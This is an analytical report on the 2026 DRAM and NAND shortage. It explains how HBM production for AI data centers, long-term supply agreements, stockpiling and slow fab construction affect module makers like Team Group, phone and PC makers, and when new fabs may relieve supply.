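HBM delivers this data quickly because it sits right beside the processor and has a very wide connection to it. One stack of HBM4, the current generation, delivers more than 2 terabytes per second, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair. A DDR5 module delivers 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. Reading 20 gigabytes of weights would take about 0.01 seconds from the stack and 0.2 to 0.4 seconds from the module.

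At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, a Micron engineer said that the computing power of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. 황 (2026), in *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM" [핫칩스 2026]* also reported that HBM stacks have grown from 4 layers of chips to as many as 16, which puts more DRAM beside each processor.

Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of HBM4 for each of its Rubin accelerators (AI processors), nine times the memory of a well-equipped PC. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators holds about 21 terabytes of HBM. Micron began shipping HBM4 for the Rubin generation in March 2026, according to Otto (2026) in *Micron*.

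An AI rack also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), which have their own memory. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe a 192-gigabyte module that lets a single rack hold more than 50 terabytes of low-power DRAM, more than twice its amount of HBM.

Flash stores the models and the data they process. The amount of flash depends on how the buyer equips the system, but the drives are huge. In December 2025, large cloud companies were testing Micron drives of 122 and 245 terabytes. The smaller one holds as much as 122 laptops with one-terabyte drives.

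### How HBM displaces more memory than it supplies

The trade ratio is the wafer area needed for one bit of HBM divided by the area needed for one bit of DDR5. Micron put it at 3 to 1 in December 2025 and said it would rise with each generation. By August 2026, Micron executive Sumit Sadana had put it at 3 to 1 for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. He expected it to reach nearly 4 to 1 as Micron moved through HBM4 to HBM4E, which is planned for 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). The ratio for HBM4 is therefore probably between the two figures.

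HBM needs more area partly because the vertical connections that run through the stack take up space on each chip. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each layer of a 16-layer stack had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 15% of the stacks would fail.

All these figures come from Micron, including the threefold figure in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. Samsung and SK Hynix design their own chips and have their own failure rates, so their ratios may differ somewhat.

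For example, a chipmaker might use all 100 of its wafers for DDR5, with the bits on each wafer counted as one unit, and then move 20 of those wafers to HBM.

| | All DDR5 | 20 wafers to HBM at 3 to 1 | 20 wafers to HBM at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| HBM | 0 | 6.7 | 5 |
| All DRAM | 100 | 86.7 | 85 |

Buyers of conventional DRAM lose 20% of their supply, while total output falls about 13%. If a chipmaker moves a share *s* of its wafers and the trade ratio is *r*, its total output falls by *s* × (1 − 1/*r*).

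The table understates the effect of a worse ratio, because AI companies need a certain number of gigabytes, not wafers. The chipmaker would have to move about 27 wafers to supply the same 6.7 units of HBM at a ratio of 4 to 1, which leaves 73 for everything else.

HBM takes three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, so the AI rack's 21 terabytes of HBM use as much wafer area as about 62 terabytes of DDR5. Including its 50 terabytes of low-power DRAM, the rack uses roughly enough wafer area to supply 3,500 PCs with 32 gigabytes each.

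Unlike in the example, the world's total output of DRAM bits has grown, because newer manufacturing processes fit more bits on a wafer. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the industry would ship around 20% more DRAM bits in 2026, but third-quarter shipments were only about 4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Counterpoint data in TechRadar. The shift to HBM probably explains part of the shortfall. But the 4% figure covers only one quarter, and chipmakers may have increased their 2025 shipments by selling from stock.

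Conversely, a chipmaker that makes one gigabyte less of HBM can make three or four gigabytes more of DDR5. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports TrendForce's finding that by mid-2026 server DDR5 modules had become more profitable than HBM. Chipmakers could therefore threaten to move capacity back to DDR5 if customers refused their HBM prices.

Some customers may also want less HBM. In August, I-Connect007 carried a TrendForce note reporting that tight supply had led Nvidia to reduce the amount of HBM in Rubin Ultra, a later version of its accelerator. That reduction helps buyers of conventional DRAM, but PC makers would get only part of the benefit, because a chipmaker that switched from HBM to server modules would still be supplying data centers.

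### Ordinary servers and storage drives

Conventional server DRAM matters at least as much to the shortage as HBM. AI agents run programs, search for information and pass work to one another, and much of this happens on CPUs. TrendForce reported in May 2026 that new AI servers were moving from one CPU for every eight accelerators to one for every four or fewer, and that Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack has one for every two. TechInsights gave a different starting point, describing a shift from about one for every four toward equal numbers. For 72 accelerators, going from one CPU per eight to one per two raises the number of CPUs from 9 to 36, each with its own DRAM.

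Cloud companies were also buying more servers for ordinary computing. In November 2025 the Taiwanese brokerage KGI expected American cloud companies' shipments of such servers to grow by as much as 50% in 2026. KGI's *2026 年財年平淡，仍需觀察市佔率流失問題* (2025) suggested several possible reasons. The companies had kept servers longer since 2022 and now had to replace many of them, and spending on AI had reduced their budgets for ordinary servers for two years. Some were also buying in 2026 what they would need in 2027, because they expected a shortage. Buying early worsens the shortage in the short run but should reduce demand later.

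Total server shipments grew 17% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). TrendForce expected faster growth in 2027.

KGI also forecast how the world's memory demand would divide among uses. Its figures are shares of bits.

| Use | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM for servers | 38% | 47% |
| DRAM for phones | 36% | 29% |
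| DRAM for PCs | 10% | 8% |
| NAND flash for data-center drives | 29% | 40% |
| NAND flash for phones | 32% | 27% |
| NAND flash for PC drives | 21% | 17% |

The DRAM forecast was probably a little low. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, estimated that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard server modules, would make up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026. The share seems likely to keep rising, since DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) forecasts that servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027.

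The comparison is inexact because KGI counted demand while TrendForce counted supply, and KGI's server category may leave out HBM. TrendForce's 51% leaves out the low-power DRAM in AI racks, so the full share for data centers must be somewhat higher.

According to Herbst, Chen told investors that AI servers and business applications were taking most DRAM output. TrendForce's figure supports that claim for the two groups combined, but it doesn't show that AI alone takes most of the output, because many RDIMMs go into ordinary servers.

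Data centers take up a larger share of DRAM wafer area than of DRAM bits, because HBM needs more wafer area per bit than other DRAM. If HBM made up 10% of all DRAM bits and RDIMMs another 41%, the two would account for 51% of bits. At a trade ratio of 3 to 1, meaning each bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of other DRAM, they would use about 59% of the wafer area.

KGI's forecast also gives a rough idea of how much memory was supposed to be left for other buyers. KGI expected server demand to grow 45%, which, together with its percentages, implies that total DRAM demand would grow about 17% and demand from everyone else would stay about level. If supply instead grew only 4% and the server share rose from 38% to 51%, the amount left for other uses would fall by about 18%. This estimate is very rough, and the true fall would be smaller if KGI's 38% left out HBM.

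KGI's 40% figure for NAND flash is still a forecast. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that flash makers were giving priority to data-center drives because consumer products were less profitable, which fits the direction KGI expected. Chinese cloud companies later cut their orders, but mostly for 2027, so the cuts may not have changed the 2026 share much. The NAND shortage looks easier to end partly because flash makers don't face a trade-off like the one between HBM and DDR5.

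KGI's price forecast was much less accurate than its forecast of the server share, which was only a few points off. KGI expected the contract price of a DDR5 chip to reach $17.20 in the last quarter of 2026, but Team Group put the price at $48 in September, almost three times as high.

### Why cloud companies keep buying at these prices

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The plans total as much as $740 billion. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of the money goes to things other than AI data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. Together, the four companies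 spend about $2 billion a day, roughly three times Team Group's revenue for all of 2025.

Early in the AI boom, in 2023 and 2024, memory made up about 8% of large cloud companies' capital spending, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by Digital Today. At that share, a doubling of memory prices raises total spending by only about 8%, which gives the companies little reason to delay a data center. In late 2025, memory made up about 10–20% of the cost of the parts in a phone or PC, according to KGI, and buyers of those devices are more likely to put off a purchase when the price goes up.

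By 2026 memory was no longer a small cost for cloud companies. SemiAnalysis forecast that it would make up about 30% of their spending that year, and TrendForce estimated 47% for a group of major cloud companies. Different price forecasts may explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double in 2026, while TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by about 270% for server DRAM and about 235% for data-center drives. At a 47% share, another doubling of memory prices would raise total spending by almost half.

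The cloud companies kept buying anyway, probably because an AI server is useless without memory. If memory makes up $47 million of a $100 million project, the other $53 million of processors, buildings and power equipment earns nothing until the memory arrives. Paying an extra $10 million for memory can then cost less than waiting. A PC brand usually loses less from a shortage, because it can build fewer machines or put less memory in each one. It also can't easily pass a large price increase on to its customers.

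This helps explain how a small shortage can raise prices so much. TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall only 1–2% short of demand in 2026, but prices rise until enough buyers give up to close the gap. If data centers take half of the supply and refuse to cut back, a 2% shortage becomes a cut of about 4% for everyone else. KGI had expected supply to meet only about 90% of DRAM demand in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave the other buyers with about a fifth less than they wanted. TrendForce's gap may be much smaller partly because PC and phone makers had already reduced their orders in response to high prices.

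TrendForce noted that some cloud companies had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more than their operations brought in, and thought they might order systems with less memory. It also forecast that cloud companies' capital spending would grow another 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would reach 68%. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on memory would more than double while spending on everything else fell by about 9%. That fall seems unlikely while the companies are still building data centers, so either the 68% is too high or they will have to spend more than TrendForce assumed.

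Chipmakers' profit margins don't fully explain why data centers come first. In the quarter that ended in early September 2026, Micron's mobile and PC business had an operating margin of 88%, the highest in the company, compared with 76% for the unit that sells to large cloud companies. Yet the mobile and PC business was the only unit that shipped less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. If Micron had allocated chips only by that quarter's margins, consumers should have received more.

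One likely reason is that Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025. HBM buyers therefore avoided much of the later price rise, and Micron still had to deliver their orders. Long-term agreements for other server memory have a similar effect. PC and phone makers may also have ordered less at the new prices, so part of the fall in Micron's shipments to them may reflect weak demand.

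Chipmakers may also be holding back some output. The market research firm IDC (2026) considers AI demand the main cause of the shortage but says the major producers have made it worse by deliberately restraining output, putting profitability ahead of volume. Micron, however, told investors in December 2025 that it was disappointed it couldn't meet its customers' demand and that the industry needed more cleanroom space (dust-free halls for making chips). Both accounts could be true, since chipmakers spent little on new halls before the boom and can't build them quickly now.

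### Team Group's move from consumers to businesses

Team Group's sales shifted toward business customers, as the wider market's did. Businesses' share of its revenue rose from 24.6% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 64.6% in the same period of 2026, according to Herbst. The rest came mainly from consumers.

AI data centers probably affect Team Group's sales indirectly rather than by buying most of its products, since the largest cloud companies buy directly from chipmakers. Smaller businesses that can no longer get enough memory from chipmakers turn to module makers, while many consumers put off buying memory because it has become so expensive.

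Revenue shares are also a poor measure of how many modules each group bought. DDR5 chips cost more than five times what they did a year before, so consumers could spend as much as they used to and still get far fewer modules.

Chen says the company followed demand and did not plan the change. That is plausible, because the mix changed quickly and a small module maker can do little about retail demand. But a company that can't get enough chips also has to choose which customers to supply. Han reported that Team Group's new plant will add capacity for AI and industrial products, so even if the shift began with demand, the company is now investing on the assumption that it will last.

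## How can a buyer willing to pay still get no memory, and who goes without?

In a simple market, a shortage raises the price until some buyers give up, and everyone still willing to pay gets served. Taken literally, Chen's warning means that this would stop working for memory at some point before mid-2027. When he spoke, Team Group was still able to make up its shortfall on the spot market. But chipmakers have promised much of their output to large customers, and they don't simply auction the rest.

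### A shortage with fixed commitments

Suppose chipmakers produce 100 units of memory and have committed 70 of them under long-term agreements. Buyers order another 50 units at $48 each, but only 30 are left.

If the price can rise, some of those buyers drop out. Assume that every $12 increase removes 10 units of orders. Buyers then want 40 units at $60 and 30 units at $72, and 30 is all the sellers have. Some buyers go without because they won't pay $72, but anyone who will pay it gets memory, so Chen would be wrong in that market.

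Now suppose sellers keep the price at $48 and ration. If they treat everyone alike, each buyer gets 60% of its order. If they first serve favored customers, who ordered 20 units, only 10 units remain for the other buyers, who ordered 30. Those buyers get a third of what they ordered, and offering $100 doesn't help them, because the sellers aren't choosing by price.

Rationing alone doesn't prove Chen right, because a customer that got chips at $48 can resell them for $72 to a buyer that was left out. Such resale helps supply the spot market. A buyer willing to pay gets no chips only if the holders won't resell, perhaps because they need the chips themselves or expect the price to rise.

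Total orders in the example are 120 units and output is 100, so the market as a whole is 17% short. Customers with agreements receive their full orders, so the whole shortage falls on everyone else. How short those other buyers are depends heavily on the share of output already committed. The table shows this by changing only the number of committed units while output and total orders stay the same.

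| Units committed | Units left | Orders for those units | Shortfall for buyers without agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 29% |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 67% |

Rationing can also make a shortage look worse than it is. Buyers who need 50 units but expect to receive only 60% of their orders may ask for 83. If buyers generally do this, sellers can fill only 36% of orders, although nobody needs more memory than before. When a module maker says it receives a third of what it ordered, some of the shortfall may come from inflated orders.

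### How much output chipmakers have committed

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC forecast described in December in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Both the share and the terms vary among chipmakers.

SK Hynix has agreements with 14 customers, including major cloud companies, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026). The agreements usually last five years. *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026) reports that prices follow the market within a range each customer negotiates, and that deposits help ensure customers buy what they planned to. If the market price rises above that range, the customer pays only the top price in the range, while everyone else bids for the remaining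 supply.

SK Hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, distinguishes that claim from the volume under signed contracts. The company plans to keep the signed share at about its present level and use the rest of its capacity flexibly as the market changes. The sold-out claim also counts volumes under negotiation, which SK Hynix considers very likely to become orders, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A newcomer with enough money could therefore still bid for some of the 2028 output, though it would compete with large customers that already have purchase plans.

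Samsung had signed 10 customers by late October and was negotiating with 10 more. It wants agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030, so the 70 units in the example match the top of its target. The agreements start at five years, and each year the two sides can extend them by one more year (박, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*). Output under such an agreement stays off the open market as long as both sides keep extending it.

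董 reported in July that a Samsung executive had said almost every customer wanted an agreement and the company could hardly meet all the requests. By October even some customers with agreements wanted more memory for the years their contracts already covered, and Samsung had little to spare, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. Samsung's customers include some of the richest companies in the world, so their unmet requests are fairly good evidence that money alone isn't enough to get memory from a chipmaker. It is less clear how much above the contract price any of them offered.

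Micron's terms are the strictest of the three. Its customers must pay a set amount even if they don't take the memory they ordered, and the price has a floor and a ceiling. By the end of July Micron had signed 16 of these agreements, and 14 of them had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. That averages $7 billion per customer, or about $1.4 billion a year over five years, more than twice Team Group's 2025 revenue.

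A module maker can't offer a chipmaker anything on that scale. Chen says Team Group has contracts but can't get the volume. He probably means older agreements that set prices and terms but don't oblige the chipmaker to deliver a fixed quantity.

The newer terms also help explain why a chipmaker might turn down a higher offer. Past memory booms ended in price collapses, and a customer that pays a deposit and accepts a minimum price protects the chipmaker in the next collapse, while a module maker that offers 50% more for one month's supply doesn't. Some large customers bring other advantages. Nvidia, for example, agreed in June to a multi-year deal to develop memory with SK Hynix as well as buy it, according to *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement* (Shilov, 2026).

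### Approved parts and stockpiles

A buyer may be unable to use the chips that are for sale. Makers of servers, phones or cars test a particular memory chip with their own processor and circuit board before approving it for production. A different chip may need new tests or a new board design, which can take months. A factory might therefore stand idle for lack of the one chip it has approved, even while traders have plenty of other memory in stock.

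This also limits how much Chinese chips can help. The chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, said in July that DDR5 from China's CXMT had become competitive, but that product validation and compatibility were among the things still limiting its effect on the world market, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (2026). Chinese demand also exceeded what Chinese chipmakers could supply.

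Stockpiling takes more chips off the market. Han (2026), in *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue*, reported that module makers were building inventory for 2027. In the example, buyers without agreements want 50 units and can get only 30, a shortfall of 40%. If they order 10 more units to keep in reserve, the shortfall grows to 50%. Keeping a reserve may make sense for each company, but it worsens the shortage for all of them until someone starts selling their stock.

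Team Group is one of the companies that benefit from holding stock and add to the scarcity by doing so. Stockpiles also make a sudden reversal possible. If their owners stop expecting higher prices, they may all try to sell at once, as module makers did with their excess memory in late 2021.

### What Team Group pays on the spot market

For a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip with a contract price of $48, the 30% to 50% premium Chen described would put the spot price at $62.40 to $72. The eight chips in a 16-gigabyte module would cost $499 to $576, compared with $384 under contract.

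Team Group pays the premium only on chips that its contracts don't deliver. For example, if contracts supplied 60% of its chips and it bought the rest at a 40% premium, its average cost would be about $55.70 per chip, 16% above the contract price. It seems to have passed such costs on easily. Herbst reported that its gross margin rose from 42.8% in the second quarter to 49.3% in the third. Some of that gain probably came from selling chips it had bought earlier for less.

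The company's sales also suggest that it was still getting memory. Its revenue grew by nearly 34% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 24.5% for chipmakers' DRAM revenue. Team Group may have drawn down some of its inventory, but a company severely short of chips would have struggled to set a sales record. So as long as Team Group can pay the premium and get the chips, the premium is evidence against the warning taken literally.

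The premium on DDR5 has probably shrunk since he spoke. The average spot price of a 16-gigabit chip was $60.33 on 27 November, 26% above September's contract price of $48, but contract prices have risen since then. If the contract price rose by the 13% to 18% that TrendForce expected for PC DRAM in the fourth quarter, it would be $54 to $57, and the premium would be only 7% to 11%.

That estimate assumes that Team Group's contract figure and the published spot average cover similar chips. If they do, the estimate counts somewhat against Chen's warning, because a growing scarcity of DDR5 should widen the premium. But it is only one reading, and the period he predicted would be worst had seven months left.

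A high spot premium over contract prices does not alone show that a chip is hard to find. In late November, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost 55% more on the spot market than it had under contract in October, yet sellers were cutting DDR4 spot prices and buyers were waiting. A large premium can remain even when the chip is easy to find, because contract prices are slow to catch up.

### Apacer's forecast of a 70% cut

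C.K. Chang, Apacer's chief executive, gave a more specific version of Chen's warning more than three months earlier. He said on 24 July and in later interviews that the major chipmakers might supply module makers with only 30% as much memory in 2027 as in 2026. He thought getting no chips at all had replaced paying too much for them as Apacer's greatest risk.

He forecasts a 70% cut in module makers' share of DRAM, not in world output. Judging by their 2025 revenue, module makers may use about a tenth of the world's DRAM. If so, the cut would move about 7% of world output to other customers. Chipmakers could make that cut while producing more DRAM than the year before.

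The effect on module makers would be much larger. A company that received 100 chips in 2026 would get 30 in 2027 and would have to find the other 70 elsewhere to maintain its sales. If every module maker tried this, together they would be seeking about 7% of the world's DRAM on a spot market that handles only a small share of it. Some would probably fail to get enough at any price they could pass on to customers. This is the most plausible way for Chen's warning to come true.

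Apacer has prepared for this by building up its inventory, which grew by 48% in three months to NT$12.4 billion ($383 million) at the end of June. If all of it were DDR5 chips at $48 each, it would be enough for about a million 16-gigabyte modules. Apacer was also arranging a loan of up to NT$4 billion ($124 million), partly to buy more chips whenever chipmakers offered them.

The inventory figure measures value, so it probably exaggerates the growth in the number of chips. Before the third quarter, memory costs were rising by roughly 50% to 100% a quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If Apacer replaced old stock with new chips at those prices, the value of its inventory could rise by 48% with few or no extra chips.

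Chang's 70% is also a steeper cut than others in the industry expected. The sources who spoke to Han in October predicted that supply from the leading chipmakers would shrink by 30% to 50% over two or three quarters. Even a cut of that size would leave many module makers unable to meet their orders with contracted supply alone.

### For which buyers and parts the warning could hold

The warning already fits HBM best. Samsung has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, and SK Hynix's customers want more than twice what it can supply. Chipmakers sell HBM directly to AI companies, so a buyer who misses out can't go to a trader. 董 reported that some customers are ordering shorter stacks to get more of them from the same supply. These companies have plenty of money but are redesigning products because they can't buy enough memory. But Chen was talking to investors in Team Group, whose DRAM products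 are ordinary modules, not HBM.

Among ordinary memory, fast DDR5 and server modules are the most likely to run out. In September the chairman of the PC maker Acer said that PC component shortages were easing and that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5 (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). Acer is a large customer, so a small module maker may find the same parts harder to get. The warning looks wrong for DDR4 and common types of NAND flash, whose sellers were cutting spot prices in November.

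Quantity and timing also matter. Someone who wants one memory stick can almost certainly find it at some price. A phone maker that needs a million identical chips within a month may not find them, because no trader holds that many and the phone maker's own order would push up the price. A factory that can wait six months, or use chips from several suppliers, has a much better chance of getting what it needs.

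Chen's claim is therefore plausible for a company that has no firm agreement and needs a large quantity of one approved part quickly. It is much less plausible for individual shoppers and companies that can switch to older or slower chips.

### Phones: fewer cheap models

Phone sales show who has already lost out, but not why. A phone maker can sell fewer phones because customers refuse the new price, because a cheap model would no longer make a profit, or because it has willing customers but no chips. Only the last supports the claim that money can't buy memory.

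IDC now expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027. It published this forecast in December, replacing the August forecast cited in Herbst's article, which predicted a 16.7% fall in 2026, the steepest annual fall on record (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). The table shows the December forecast in millions of devices. The 2025 figures for Android phones and PCs, and the 2026 figure for Android phones, are calculated from IDC's percentages.

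| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Android phones | About 1,000 | About 780 | 660 |
| PCs | About 296 | 255 | 227 |

The December forecast is about 35 million phones higher than the August one for 2026 and 72 million lower for 2027. This may be partly because phone makers moved production from 2027 into 2026. In October IDC reported that some had raised their production plans, despite weak sales, because they expected components to become scarcer in 2027.

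Phones priced below $200 account for the whole expected decline in phone shipments. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million of them in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). That is a fall of 353 million, while the whole market loses 314 million, so shipments of phones at $200 or more would rise by about 39 million. Some of this shift is only the result of price rises, since a phone that goes from $180 to $220 moves into the higher price group.

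The cheapest phones are disappearing mainly because they have become unprofitable. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. The maker of a $900 phone can absorb a $20 increase in memory costs or pass it on to customers. The maker of a $90 phone could perhaps still buy the chips, but it may then lose money on every phone.

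Richer buyers lose less. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, while Android shipments fall 15.8%. It also expects the average phone to cost $682 that year, up 16.5%, so phone makers' total revenue would grow slightly despite far fewer sales.

Apple has reportedly cut component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro models after raising their starting prices by $100. The timing suggests that the higher prices reduced demand, but a memory shortage could also explain the cuts, because a company short of memory would order fewer of the other parts too. Lilly reported that Apple has also warned about memory costs.

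Belonging to the largest memory chipmaker hasn't protected Samsung's phone business. Samsung says memory for mobile devices has been in short supply since the last quarter of 2025. Its mobile and network business had an operating loss of 600 billion won (about $450 million) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박, while the company as a whole earned a record profit. Samsung plans to concentrate on its most expensive phones in 2027.

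High prices, rather than a lack of chips, probably caused most of the loss in phone sales in the third quarter. Shipments fell 22% from a year earlier, to 255.3 million. IDC reported that many people were keeping their old phones longer, and it expected attractive holiday discounts. Makers that could not build enough phones would have little reason to discount them, and a company without chips can't raise its production plans.

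Supply problems still played some part. In February IDC attributed the decline to both supply constraints and weaker demand at higher prices, and expected smaller phone makers to leave the market, according to I-Connect007's *Global Smartphone Market Set to Fall 13% in 2026 Amid Memory Shortage* (2026). It is hard to know how many more phones makers could have sold if they had been able to build them, because companies seldom publish their unfilled orders. That number could grow in 2027, because IDC expects memory supply to stay limited and new capacity to go to AI and servers first.

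### PCs, cars and small devices

PC makers face similar pressure. According to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, to the lowest level since 2005. It expects a slight rebound in 2028. In January, the contract manufacturer Compal had expected only a low single-digit percentage fall for 2026.

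Compal's chief executive also said that memory could rise from 15–18% of the cost of a PC's materials to as much as 35–40% (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan's Compal warns rising memory prices to impact industry into 2027*). If the other parts cost the same, memory prices would triple and the materials for the whole PC would cost about a third more. An increase of that size can explain a large loss of sales even if every PC maker gets all the chips it orders.

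Shops also still had PCs to sell. In early December IDC noted that some laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory cost less than $500, and warned that the holiday season might be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price. At September's contract price, the memory chips alone would cost more than three-quarters of that, so the makers of those laptops had probably bought their memory much earlier or on better terms. PC makers may find it harder to build enough machines once that memory runs out, but high prices seem to explain most of the sales lost in 2026.

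At least some makers of small devices seem to have kept building them by changing the memory inside. AP Memory, a Taiwanese company that designs low-power memory for wearables and other connected devices, said the DRAM shortage had forced customers to switch from standard chips to its products, according to the blog Borecraft (2026). Its revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to NT$2.1 billion. AP Memory has an interest in saying so, however, and some customers may have found standard DRAM too expensive rather than unavailable.

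There is more evidence that carmakers are worried about memory supply than that they have lost production. Tom's Hardware said in July that the shortage was reportedly affecting car prices. General Motors and other carmakers have signed long-term agreements with Micron, and carmakers are also asking Samsung for similar agreements.

Cars would still be a good test of Chen's warning. An extra $100 for memory can make a cheap phone unprofitable, but it adds only 0.25% to the price of a $40,000 car. A carmaker would pay many times the normal price for a chip rather than stop a production line. If carmakers stopped lines because they could not get memory, high prices would be a poor explanation, and Chen's claim that money can't buy goods would be much harder to dismiss.

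## When can new factories end the shortage?

New factories probably can't end the DRAM shortage before the second half of 2028, which is also the earliest date Chen gave for a balanced market. Several new fabs start up in 2027, but a fab takes several quarters after its first wafers to add much to world supply. Chen's date for the end of the worst period, mid-2027, looks somewhat early because very little memory from the new fabs will have reached customers by then, and AI demand is still growing.

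### From decision to output

The durations in this table are approximate, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The chipmaker gets permits, power and water | Months at an existing site, sometimes years at a new one |
| Building and cleanroom | Builders put up the fab and fit out its cleanroom | Two years or more |
| Equipment | Technicians install the first machines and connect them to gas, chemicals and pure water | Several months |
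| Trial production | Engineers adjust the process until enough chips work, and customers test samples | Several months to a year |
| Volume | The chipmaker adds machines in stages until the fab is full | Several quarters or more |

SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, was a fairly fast project. It extends an existing fab and cost more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion). SK Hynix spent two years on construction, opened the cleanroom early and began moving in machines by October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025). The company planned to make HBM there from 2026.

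A new site takes much longer. Micron announced a campus in New York State in October 2022, broke ground in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030.

Delivery times for machines matter more now because all the large chipmakers are equipping fabs at once. A wafer passes through many kinds of machine, so a late delivery of one kind can hold up a whole production line. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nanya told investors on 12 October 2026 that equipment suppliers were taking longer to deliver and raising their prices, according to 三立新聞網's *南亞科客製DRAM出貨 未來規劃曝*. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* also gives equipment deliveries as one reason higher spending has not yet produced much more DRAM.

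The newest DRAM processes need EUV machines, which print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Micron has signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML, according to Dolphin Research's summary of Micron's June 2026 earnings call. The agreement should protect Micron from the longest waits, but it may make smaller chipmakers wait longer.

Record spending is therefore a poor guide to supply in the near future. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the half-year to early March 2027, and more in the following half-year. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, which still have to be filled with machines.

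### Faster ways to add output

A chipmaker can save time by buying a finished building. Micron agreed in January 2026 to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC $1.8 billion for a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan. The price covered the land, building and cleanroom but no production machines, according to I-Connect007's *Micron's Acquisition of PSMC's Tongluo Fab Could Lift Global DRAM Supply Outlook*. Micron expects substantial shipments from Tongluo by mid-2027, so even with a finished building it needs about a year and a half from the announcement of the deal.

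Chipmakers can also convert space they already have. In late 2025, Samsung was cutting NAND flash production to make more DRAM, and SK Hynix was converting part of its Cheongju site to make HBM, according to TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers*. SK Hynix's conversion does not increase the supply of PC memory.

Moving a line to a newer manufacturing process doesn't require a new building either. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* estimates that a wafer on Samsung's 1c process holds about 70% more bits than one on its older 1a process, if the same share of chips works. But a new process usually produces many faulty chips at first. If the share of working chips is below about 59% of the old process's share, the chipmaker gets fewer usable bits per wafer than before. It may also have to stop lines while it changes the machines.

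SK Hynix warned investors in October that each new process now brings a smaller gain in bits. 董 reported that the company also told them more investment and fabs do not automatically mean more supply, because HBM and other advanced products take more resources to make.

### The main new fabs

Micron gave its latest schedule on an earnings call on 30 September 2026. 华尔街见闻's *美光电话会* (2026) is an AI-assisted Chinese translation of that call. SK Hynix has given fewer dates. The dates in the table's last column are estimates, most of them about a year after first output.

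| Fab | Planned products | First output | Large volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P4L, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM | Already running | Rising in stages |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM and other products | 2026 | 2027 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | By mid-2027 | Late 2027 to 2028 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | DRAM | Mid-2027 | 2028 |
| SK Hynix first fab, Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | 2027 | 2028 |
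| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | Second half of 2028 | 2029 |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | DRAM | End of 2028 | 2029 |
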